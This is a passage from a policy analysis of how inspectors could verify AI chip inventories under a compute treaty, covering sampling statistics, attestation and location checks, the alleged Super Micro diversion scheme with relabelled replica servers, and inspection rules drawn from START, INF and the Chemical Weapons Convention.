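Let f be the fraction of registered chips that are missing. A randomly drawn chip is present with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all find their chips with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips don't match the registry, inspectors need n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f) random checks to find at least one mismatch with probability P. For P = 95% and a small f, n is about 3 ÷ f.

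If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing, f is 1% and inspectors need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the gap. Under the earlier assumptions, a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days needs only 290 chips. If that many are missing, f is 0.29% and inspectors need about 1,030 checks, because 300 would detect the gap only 58% of the time. Taking the 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run from this one site would leave it 29% short, and nine checks would be enough.

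The formula assumes that each draw leaves the odds unchanged, as if inspectors could draw the same chip twice. In practice they would not check a chip twice, so each chip they find slightly raises the chance that the next one is missing. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For a site with N chips, of which M are missing, it gives:

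P = 1 − [(N − M) ÷ N] × [(N − M − 1) ÷ (N − 1)] × … × [(N − M − n + 1) ÷ (N − n + 1)]

The simple formula and the exact one give nearly the same answer when the sample is a small part of the site. With 290 chips missing from 100,000, the simple formula gives 1,032 checks and the exact one 1,027. The difference matters more at small sites. If 10 of 1,000 chips are missing, the simple formula gives 299 checks and the exact one 258. The simple formula does not work when inspectors are looking for a single chip. To have a 95% chance of finding one missing chip among 100,000, they must check 95,000, but the simple formula gives almost 300,000, three times as many chips as the site has.

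Chips probably leave a building in whole servers, so the chance of detection depends on how many servers inspectors check rather than how many chips they read. If 125 servers are missing, or 1% of the total, inspectors need to visit about 300 of the recorded server positions. Reading all eight chips in each of 38 servers would also cover about 300 chips, but it would provide only 38 independent draws, and the chance of detection would fall to 32%.

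A violator could also take chips from several sites. Taking 29 from each of ten such sites would yield 290, but inspectors at any one site would need to check about 9,800 chips for a 95% chance of finding one missing. Shavit discusses the similar case of several owners each contributing a few chips to a shared run, and suggests treating them all as one large owner. In this example, a single sample of about 10,300 from the combined million chips would give inspectors the same 95% chance, with about 1,030 checks per site.

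Shavit's formula for the sample has the same form as the simple one above, though his inspectors would also read a log of each chip's past activity. He assumes a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. He thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching runs one-tenth the size requires a sample ten times as large, so a 10^24 FLOP limit would require more than 2,000 inspectors.

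*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Grunewald) gives a much lower cost estimate for a scheme in which exporters' customers hire accredited private auditors. About 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. On each visit, the auditor would count the servers and examine a small number closely. The count would reveal empty racks but could miss replicas. If 1% of the chips at a site were replicas and the auditor examined ten chips, the chance of finding a replica would be just under 10%. The estimate is therefore more convincing for smugglers who leave racks empty than for a state that fills them with replicas. Six months is also too slow for a treaty,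 because a 100-day training run would already have finished.

### When substitutes pass the check

So far, every missing chip has left a gap that any inspector would notice. If the violator fills the gap with a substitute, the inspector notices only with some probability d. A random check then exposes a violation with probability f × d, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

Halving d therefore has the same effect as halving the number of missing chips, and it roughly doubles the sample. For the site of 100,000, a 95% chance of detection requires:

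| Chance that a check exposes a substitute (d) | Checks if 1,000 are missing | Checks if 290 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1,030 |
| 90% | 330 | 1,150 |
| 50% | 600 | 2,060 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 10,300 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row is more realistic than it looks, because a violator would probably make all its replicas in the same way. If one label fools the inspectors, the rest will too, and checking more labels will add nothing. If inspectors read the labels of 3,000 chips and run a stronger test on a random 300 of them, and every replica passes the label check, then the 95% chance of detecting 1,000 replicas comes entirely from the 300 stronger tests. The other 2,700 checks force the violator to copy labels well, which is only a minor inconvenience for a state.

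### Labels, keys and microscopes

Inspectors have roughly three ways to examine a chip:

| Check | What a substitute needs to pass | Disruption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading labels and numbers | A good copy of the label, and false software if inspectors read the number electronically | Little or none | A few minutes of an inspector's time |
| Attestation and a timed calculation | The registered chip's secret key and comparable hardware | The server stops its normal work | Staff time and lost computing |
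| Destructive examination | A chip with the same circuits and no trace of tampering | The owner loses the chip | A replacement and laboratory work |

Even though labels are easy to copy, reading them is a cheap way to find clerical errors and empty racks.

Attestation is much stronger, but inspectors should disconnect the server from outside networks before they send the challenge. Otherwise a dummy could forward the challenge to the genuine chip in another building and return its answer. The timed calculation guards against a violator who has extracted the chip's key and put it in a cheap device, which could answer every challenge correctly but could not do an H100's work.

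The operator also has to stop using the server for a while. Operators usually "drain" a server first, which means letting current jobs finish without starting new ones. Cui and colleagues describe one fault on Delta that took 23 hours from the start of draining to the end of the reboot, and another in which a reboot took two minutes. If inspectors tested 300 servers and each was out of use for 23 hours, the site would lose 6,900 server-hours, about 0.006% of its yearly total. The interruption is probably more serious than the lost hours, because a large training run uses thousands of chips in step and may have to pause when one server drops out.

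An owner might still defeat attestation by extracting the key. Shavit expects this to leave damage, so inspectors would also look for that. Scher and Thiergart think the damage would be easy to check for if the chips were originally tamper-evident. For other chips, inspectors may have to open the package and compare the circuits with the maker's design, which the maker guards closely and would have to share. Unlike attestation, this comparison also works on chips that no longer work.

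Destroying a large sample would be expensive. Grunewald's figures imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so destroying 300 chips would cost $15 million and destroying 1,030 would cost about $52 million. Destroying only ten would cost $500,000, but it would give a 95% chance of finding a substitute only if at least about 26% of the chips were substitutes. Destructive examination therefore makes more sense for chips that inspectors already suspect, with perhaps a few random ones to discourage sophisticated forgery.

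When checking a state, inspectors should choose the chips for attestation at random. If they tested only chips with suspicious labels, a violator with convincing labels would never face this stronger test.

### Chips that move during the audit

A slow audit gives the operator time to move chips around. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, a team of ten would need about seven working days for 300 full checks and more than four weeks for 1,030.

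An operator could hide missing chips by moving servers between sites after one inspection and before the next. For example, two sites an hour's drive apart might each have 50,000 registered chips, with 1,000 missing from the second. If inspectors finish at the first site on Monday, the operator could drive 125 servers from there to the second site that night and relabel them. On Tuesday every sampled chip would seem to be in place, because the inspectors would be counting some hardware twice.

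Attestation would expose this trick because the chips from the first site would still respond with their own keys. But it would not catch an operator who brought back the right chips. With a few days' notice, the operator could fetch all 1,000 from an undeclared building nearby, pass the audit and return them afterwards, though it would have to interrupt its secret run.

Inspectors can make both tricks harder by counting at all nearby sites at once. Teams would arrive at the same hour, stop equipment from entering or leaving, and then draw their samples. Scher and colleagues' rule requiring 14 days' notice of transfers would help, because inspectors would already know which shipments were legitimate. The teams would have to keep blocking equipment movements until they had finished, or at least seal the sampled racks first and run the slower tests later.

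Simultaneous counts need many inspectors on the same day, even if the yearly workload is modest. It might be cheaper to combine one physical visit with video walkthroughs elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald describe a walkthrough in which a remote auditor directs staff carrying a camera, tells them which racks to open and asks them to hold up a new code to show that the video is live. They rate its effectiveness "medium", compared with "high" for inspection in person.

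### Random return requests

Owners could also send sampled chips to a neutral inspection site, as Shavit suggests, after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. Owners who do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres might prefer this.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a faster version for export enforcement. The regulator draws serial numbers at random from a registry and orders the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Owners must use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from somewhere else. Staff there check each chip's identifiers against the records and return it. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, leads to an investigation or an on-site audit.

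The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country when the order arrived. The offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. To limit downtime, the regulator could lend the owner a chip from a reserve stock.

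They argue that owners would hardly notice the extra work, because data centres already replace failed chips. The 0.45% yearly rate they cite comes from Delta and is based on only six replacements among 1,056 chips. Cui and colleagues report that four of the 448 A100s, an older Nvidia model, needed replacing in 895 days (about 0.36% a year), and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days (about 0.82% a year). With so few failures, the true combined rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1%. The H100s were also newly installed and lightly used, so a busy training cluster might have a different rate.

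Even if the annual replacement rate of 0.45% is right, it is only evidence that operators know how to replace chips. The extra burden depends on how many chips inspectors request. The site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, so a few dozen requests would add little. If inspectors relied on returns alone and wanted a 95% chance of noticing 290 missing chips, they would request about 1,030 in each round. One round a year would more than triple the number of chips removed, and quarterly rounds would increase it about tenfold.

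Return requests are also better at detecting smuggling across borders than cheating by a state. A smuggler who has sent chips abroad may be unable to bring one back within two days, but a state that has moved chips to a secret site on its own territory can pull out the requested chip, send it to the office in time and continue the forbidden training run with the rest. To catch this, inspectors have to check the rack where the chip is supposed to be before the state can put it back.

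## What has chip export enforcement shown about such checks?

US export enforcement is the closest thing to a working test of chip records and site visits. The United States requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and checks some deliveries abroad. Its officers must deal with buyers who can copy a label, but the officers make few visits and have weaker rights of entry than a treaty could give them.

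### How an end-use check works

BIS calls these checks end-use checks. Before BIS decides on a licence, an officer may make a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods. After delivery, an officer may make a post-shipment verification by going to the buyer's premises and looking for the goods. An "unfavorable" result should start an investigation. If the officer cannot establish the facts, the result is "unverified", and BIS should take enforcement action.

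BIS made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, on all kinds of controlled goods, according to a bill reproduced on Congress.wiki. Grunewald estimated that private auditors would make about 840 inspections a year for every million AI chips. At that rate, 1,400 checks would cover about 8% of the world's frontier AI chips, even if BIS checked nothing else.

According to the same bill, only 11 export control officers were stationed abroad in 2025, some of them responsible for several countries. Axios (2025) reported 12, with a plan for 30. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to over 65. It would also raise BIS's budget from $235 million to $450 million and add 290 enforcement agents. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give BIS enough resources for its task. The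 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan for working out what it needs.

The Commerce Department's inspector general audited the checks twice in 2026. In June, Commerce OIG (2026) reported that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. This low rate is a smaller problem than it seems, since the random sample of 300 chips in the earlier example was only 0.3% of the site's 100,000. The May audit was more serious. Commerce OIG (2026) reported that evidence from inspections did not reach supervisors for review and that BIS had no detailed procedures for the checks. Staff also did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result or complete enforcement action after an unverified one, and even a competent inspection does little to deter violators if nobody acts on the result.

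Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the maximum administrative fine as about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler has a 1% chance of being caught and would be fined twice the value of the goods, then by the deterrence formula used earlier, smuggling is worthwhile whenever the profit exceeds about 2% of that value. Prison sentences strengthen the deterrent for individuals, but a company that treats fines as a business expense would have little reason to stop.

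### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

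According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, which used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

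The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to hide the missing servers in warehouses where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. They displayed some of the replicas for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and later used them for a Commerce Department inspection. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies this inspection as a post-shipment verification in December. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

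The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027. Supermicro dismissed some employees after an internal investigation. It also received a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, Fortune (2026) reported.

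The defendants allegedly had an answer for each layer of checking:

| Check | How the defendants allegedly got round it | What would have been harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| End-user papers | False documents naming Company-1 as the user | Records from outsiders, such as the electricity supplier |
| Super Micro's holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to have them removed | A hold that only an outside body can lift |
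| Proof that Company-1 had room for the servers | False leases for data-centre space | A visit to the leased rooms |
| Super Micro's audits | Replicas, managed access and a "friendly" auditor | Auditors whom the seller does not choose |
| Commerce Department inspection | Relabelled replicas and an impostor | Switching on a server, and checking names against a list sent in advance |

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed something was wrong and, as Company-1's orders grew, held shipments and started audits. Colleagues who wanted the sales allegedly undermined them. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes another company auditor who, prosecutors say, was off site at Company-1's expense when he should have been inspecting. A treaty inspectorate should therefore choose its own staff for each visit and send at least two people.

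It is less clear that the Commerce inspection failed. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the charges followed about three months later. Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspection a "high" rating, which makes sense only if inspectors test the equipment, as the pair's audit steps require.

The real servers had allegedly gone, so most or all of the machines on display may have been replicas. In that case, an inspector who picked one at random and tried to run it would probably have exposed the scheme, without needing a sample of 300 or 1,000. Attestation would also have exposed it. A warehouse may not have a suitable electricity supply for running a server, since an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts under load on Scher and Thiergart's figures. Inspectors could instead test the chosen server at a working data centre.

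They could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. At the price used earlier, about $50,000 per chip, $510 million buys roughly 10,200 chips. Running that many H100s would draw about 13 megawatts, which would show up in electricity bills. A genuine customer may store new servers for some weeks, but few would leave $510 million of equipment in boxes from May to December. A registry could limit how long chips may stay in storage before they must respond, from a declared site, to a challenge.

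The December inspection also came too late for a treaty's purposes, roughly 200 days after the mid-May shipments. Once installed, 10,200 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 28 days at 40% utilisation. A 10^26 FLOP run would take about 284 days, so exposing the diversion in December might still have left time to stop that run.

### How many chips get through

Police work has exposed other schemes. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes Alan Hao Hsu, whose Texas company had been inactive for years before it began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024. The company gave a false address and operated from a vacant office suite. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of them reached China. A visit to the office might have stopped the first sale. In a related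 case, an undercover agent watched workers replace Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

Sellers' checks sometimes work. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced charges against three people accused of trying to buy chips for China through Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the buyers had failed its due diligence and that it had supplied them with no chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this account, and stopping one group gives little indication of how many others get through.

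No reliable total exists for smuggled chips, partly because successful smugglers leave no court record. The Next Web cites a *Financial Times* estimate that about $1 billion worth of advanced AI processors reached China in the three months after controls tightened. At $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips, or fewer if Chinese buyers paid more than the normal price. The Next Web gives no method or range for the estimate, so the estimate is weak evidence for a yearly rate.

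Court cases give a second rough estimate. The low end counts the $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted through Company-1 and the $50 million worth of chips from Hsu. The high end assumes that everything Company-1 bought went to China, and adds $300 million worth of servers from a separate case in which a technology executive was arrested, according to Tom's Hardware. At $50,000 per chip, the range is about 11,000 to 57,000 chips. The prices are approximate, and most of the allegations have not been tested in court. The range also leaves out undiscovered schemes, so it is not an upper limit on smuggling. It may overlap with the *Financial Times* figure, so the two should not be added together.

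Even the high end of that range is under 0.3% of the world's frontier AI chips. That might be tolerable for an export policy meant to slow a rival down. A treaty has much less room for error, because 57,000 H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 51 days.

### Inventories and location checks

The United States already requires some foreign operators to keep the kind of inventory an inspector needs. Data centres can apply to become Data Center Validated End Users, which lets them receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Avellar and Grunewald note that these data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year in return, and suggest requiring other buyers to keep inventories too. Reports every six months would help trace smuggled chips but are too far apart to catch a 100-day training run.

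Location checks by timed reply could report much more often. The calculation behind them is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives a correctly signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip, or at least its key, must be within 750 kilometres of the server, even at the vacuum speed. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong or near the server on a slow connection.

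If an owner delays a chip's replies to blur its position, the verifier can treat the chip as unverified and arrange a visit. An owner can use fast private fibre to make a distant chip seem close only if the verifier underestimates how fast signals can travel. For example, a verifier might assume from ordinary internet traffic that a 10-millisecond reply comes from within 500 kilometres, when over a direct fibre link it could come from 1,000 kilometres away. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum removes this error but increases the radius to 1,500 kilometres, so the network needs more servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks around high-risk countries and a registry that ties each chip to a location.

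Nvidia's version measures delays to servers that the company runs. Nvidia presented the fleet-management software in December 2025 as opt-in, and smugglers have no reason to opt in. The Chip Security Act would remove that choice. The House committee has approved the bill, and the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill includes a companion version, according to a Mondaq briefing. The House text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", so methods other than timed replies could qualify.

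Mandatory location software would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, provided that a failure to reply was treated as a warning. Servers running in China would have replied too slowly to pass as Southeast Asian ones. If their new owners had disconnected them from the internet, they would not have replied at all, but neither would legitimate servers still in boxes. A deadline for taking servers out of storage would distinguish the two cases, because owners could not keep claiming that the servers had yet to be installed.

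### The November 2026 rule and Malaysia's plan

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule about remote access, which lets a company rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The Vanguard USA reports that exporters need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of the chips' combined processing power. The limit applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the reported terms, data centres and exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

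Twelve million units correspond to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 39 days, but a 10^25 FLOP run would take more than a year. The rule would therefore still allow some training that the strictest treaty proposals prohibit. It counts chips across linked data centres, so an operator should not be able to avoid it by dividing one cluster into several. But a customer might rent 750 H100s at each of 39 apparently unrelated sites, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days if it could make them work together. Whether the rule catches this depends on how BIS interprets "linked" and whether anyone compares the sites' customer lists.

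The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Chips for American-headquartered companies are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, after which the public has 60 days to comment and data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. An operator might falsely describe other work as a recommender system, and an inspector who only counts chips could not detect this.

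Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes), according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could expose the pattern in the Super Micro allegations. A company that imported 10,000 H100s and passed them on would report a large import but almost none of the 13 megawatts needed to run them. The comparison would be more reliable if officials got the import figures from customs and the power figures from the electricity supplier, since an operator that lies about one could lie about both.

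### Facing a government instead of a smuggler

BIS has limited reach outside the United States. Foreign resellers are legally bound by its rules, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need company records and might need to travel abroad. Even a host government willing to investigate can have trouble getting a company to cooperate. On 13 November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was investigating possible false declarations about servers and that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive.

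A treaty could remove much of this difficulty by giving inspectors the right to enter declared sites and switch on servers, requiring every owner to keep a current inventory, and obliging governments to produce company records. BIS has never had such rights across a whole country, so its low number of visits does not show that a treaty inspectorate would be equally stretched. The number does suggest how much staff the parties would have to pay for. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors, for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, is more than three times the roughly 65 officers BIS hopes to have abroad for all controlled goods.

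However, American investigators had some advantages that treaty inspectors would lack. They could arrest two of the defendants in California, offer one of them a plea agreement and demand documents from an American company, and they had surveillance footage of the replicas. A state that broke a treaty could protect the people involved and withhold such footage. It could also supply a genuine lease, a genuine law firm and an electricity bill from a state-owned supplier, so several of the better checks in the table would no longer be independent. Physical tests of the chips, such as having them multiply large matrices, would remain more useful because an empty case would still fail them.

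A government also has more ways to replace missing hardware. The defendants allegedly used non-working replicas because they were cheap and looked right. A state with its own chip industry could fill the racks with working chips of another type. These would pass a power check and perhaps a slow calculation test, so inspectors would need attestation or, for some chips, destructive examination.

The United States would also have less leverage over a state that makes its own chips. A data centre in Malaysia that refuses an American check may lose access to future chips, and BIS can put its owner on a restricted list. If China refused a check, the United States could leave the treaty, but it could not shut down China's chip supply.

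Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a chance to test these methods before an international agreement depends on them. BIS could make the test more informative by planting known replicas in trial inspections and publishing how many its officers find. The results would measure the chance that a check exposes a substitute, which is currently an assumption in the sampling calculations. They would cover only the kinds of replica BIS had thought of, and a state's engineers might make replicas that are harder to detect.

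## What access would inspectors need, and what secrets would it expose?

American export officers often depend on a foreign owner or government to let them in. A treaty could settle in advance which areas inspectors may enter, how much warning they must give and who operates the cameras. Each right granted to inspectors would let people from a rival state see something valuable, so governments would probably bargain over every one. No government has negotiated such rules for AI data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote detailed ones for missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for suspected weapons sites.

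The table lists five levels of access. The notice periods and rights in the first four rows come from those treaties, and the last column applies them to AI chips. "The host" is the inspected party.

| Access | Notice | What inspectors may see and touch | Photographs and questions | Violation it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit | 72 hours, with the site named | Agreed items, such as equipment awaiting destruction | The host takes the photographs; questions go through an escort | Working chips passed off as scrap |
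| Short-notice visit | 16 hours, with the site named only after landing | Declared items, their identifiers, and any space big enough to hide another | The same | Registered chips missing, or unregistered ones present |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 hours before entry | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Inspectors film the exits; the host photographs the inside; staff answer questions with an official present | An undeclared cluster in a suspected building |
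| Permanent presence at the gate | None once installed | Departing vehicles and containers, but not the plant | Inspectors' own sensors and scanners; questions through an escort | Chips leaving unrecorded |
| Permanent presence inside | None | Racks at any hour, with tests on request | Still to be negotiated | A swap between visits, or a forbidden run in progress |

### Counting visits under START

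Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make 15 visits a year to check the other's latest declared numbers, with no more than two at any one site. The rules appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. A team of up to ten gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival without naming the site it would inspect. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader gave the escort the site's name and coordinates. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles, and any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one, from leaving the site. It then had nine hours to bring the team there, or 24 for bases with road-mobile missiles.

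On arrival, the escort gave the inspectors a count and an annotated site plan. They had 24 hours to compare these with what they found, or up to 32 if the escort agreed. They could measure objects, read the unique identifiers on mobile missiles and stand at the exits. They could not use a camera, but they could ask the escort to photograph anything that puzzled them, and each side kept a print. They also had to go through the escort to ask the base's staff questions.

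Much of this would suit a data centre. Naming the site late would leave little time to bring back missing chips, and freezing departures would give inspectors a fixed stock to sample. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*, START inspectors could confirm both the declared number of items and the absence of any others. Chip inspections should do the same. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of START inspections in the treaty's first few years, so the two militaries had plenty of practice with these rules.

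The quota would transfer less well. Suppose a state has 100 declared data centres and its rival may make 15 visits a year, each to a different site and each certain to expose any violation there. About four of those visits would fall within a given 100 days, so a 100-day training run at one site would face roughly a 4% chance of exposure. By the deterrence formula used earlier, the loss from being caught would have to be about 23 times the gain. The limit of two visits per site is also a problem, because an operator who receives the second visit in March knows that nobody will return for the same kind of check before January.

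### Thirty inspectors at the gate

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes it as the first arms control treaty between the two countries to include intrusive checks such as inspections. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year after that. It also allowed each side to keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories.

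In June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant, which made the Pershing II missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). The Americans chose to monitor the Votkinsk plant near the Urals, which had made the SS-20 and was then closed to foreigners. Votkinsk still built the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted, so the Americans had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without entering the factory.

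Under the INF inspection protocol, inspectors could check whether loads leaving a missile factory contained banned missiles. Large loads left through one gate, and sensors covered at most two other exits. Inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, including railway wagons, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile. The factory declared any larger load before it reached the gate. If the factory said a large covered object was not a missile, it had to prove this. If it declared a permitted missile, inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents, and eight times a year they could look inside.

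The size rule protected most of the factory's secrets and barely weakened the inspections, because a smaller crate could not have held what the inspectors were looking for. AI chips are too small for such a rule, so gate inspectors at a data centre would have to search cars and bags as well as lorries. To catch unregistered chips, they would also have to search what comes in, which the INF inspectors did not do.

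At the replacement rate cited earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would send out only about nine failed chips a week, so a single equipment door with a scanner could probably handle them. But inspectors at the gate would learn almost nothing about what the chips were doing, and they wouldn't see a finished model leave, because it would be sent out over a network cable.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

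START inspectors could visit only sites on agreed lists, even for "suspect-site" inspections. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go to any place on a member's territory. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state requesting the inspection explains its suspicion and marks a perimeter around the site. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It may propose a wider perimeter and argue about it for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the location, but it must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their landing. A state that uses every delay can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in.

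During the wait, inspectors film the exits and may check departing vehicles, but people on foot and private passenger cars are exempt. These exemptions may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because inspectors can take wipes, air and soil samples, which may still hold traces after the chemicals are gone. But a removed chip leaves only an empty slot and perhaps some cables. The 290 H100s needed for a 10^24 FLOP run in 100 days fill about 37 servers, which staff could drive away in their own cars well within five days. They could copy the model even faster. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a 10-gigabit link can copy that in under half an hour.

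The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter on timing. The state must grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each party would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The draft's weakness is that every challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and the 24-hour deadline would apply only once it had agreed to the visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority of the council votes to stop it.

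States have been reluctant to use even the stronger right. None had requested a challenge inspection by the time Greengarden (2020) described the step as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations. Governments may also have feared that a search would find nothing, embarrassing the accuser and helping to clear the accused. The record fits both explanations, so a treaty on AI should not rely on challenge inspections as its main check.

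The Convention's rules on managed access let a host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. The host may also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a breach. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.

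### A visit to a data centre with a military tenant

Suppose a cloud company runs a site with 100,000 H100s in ten halls and leases one hall, with 10,000 chips, to the country's defence ministry. Ten inspectors follow START's timetable. They give notice on Sunday, land on Monday morning and name the site at noon. From one o'clock, nothing that could hold a chip may leave the site. The inspectors arrive by nine in the evening, receive the chip count and the rack plan, and draw their sample.

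Five pairs of inspectors, spending five minutes on each label, could read 300 labels in about five hours, well within a 24-hour visit. Full checks, which also test whether the chips work, are much slower. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 a year per inspector, the ten inspectors would complete about 43 in a working day. If 1% of the chips were replicas with good labels, they would have only a 35% chance of finding one. They would need to stay longer than START allowed, or seal the sampled racks and test them over the following days.

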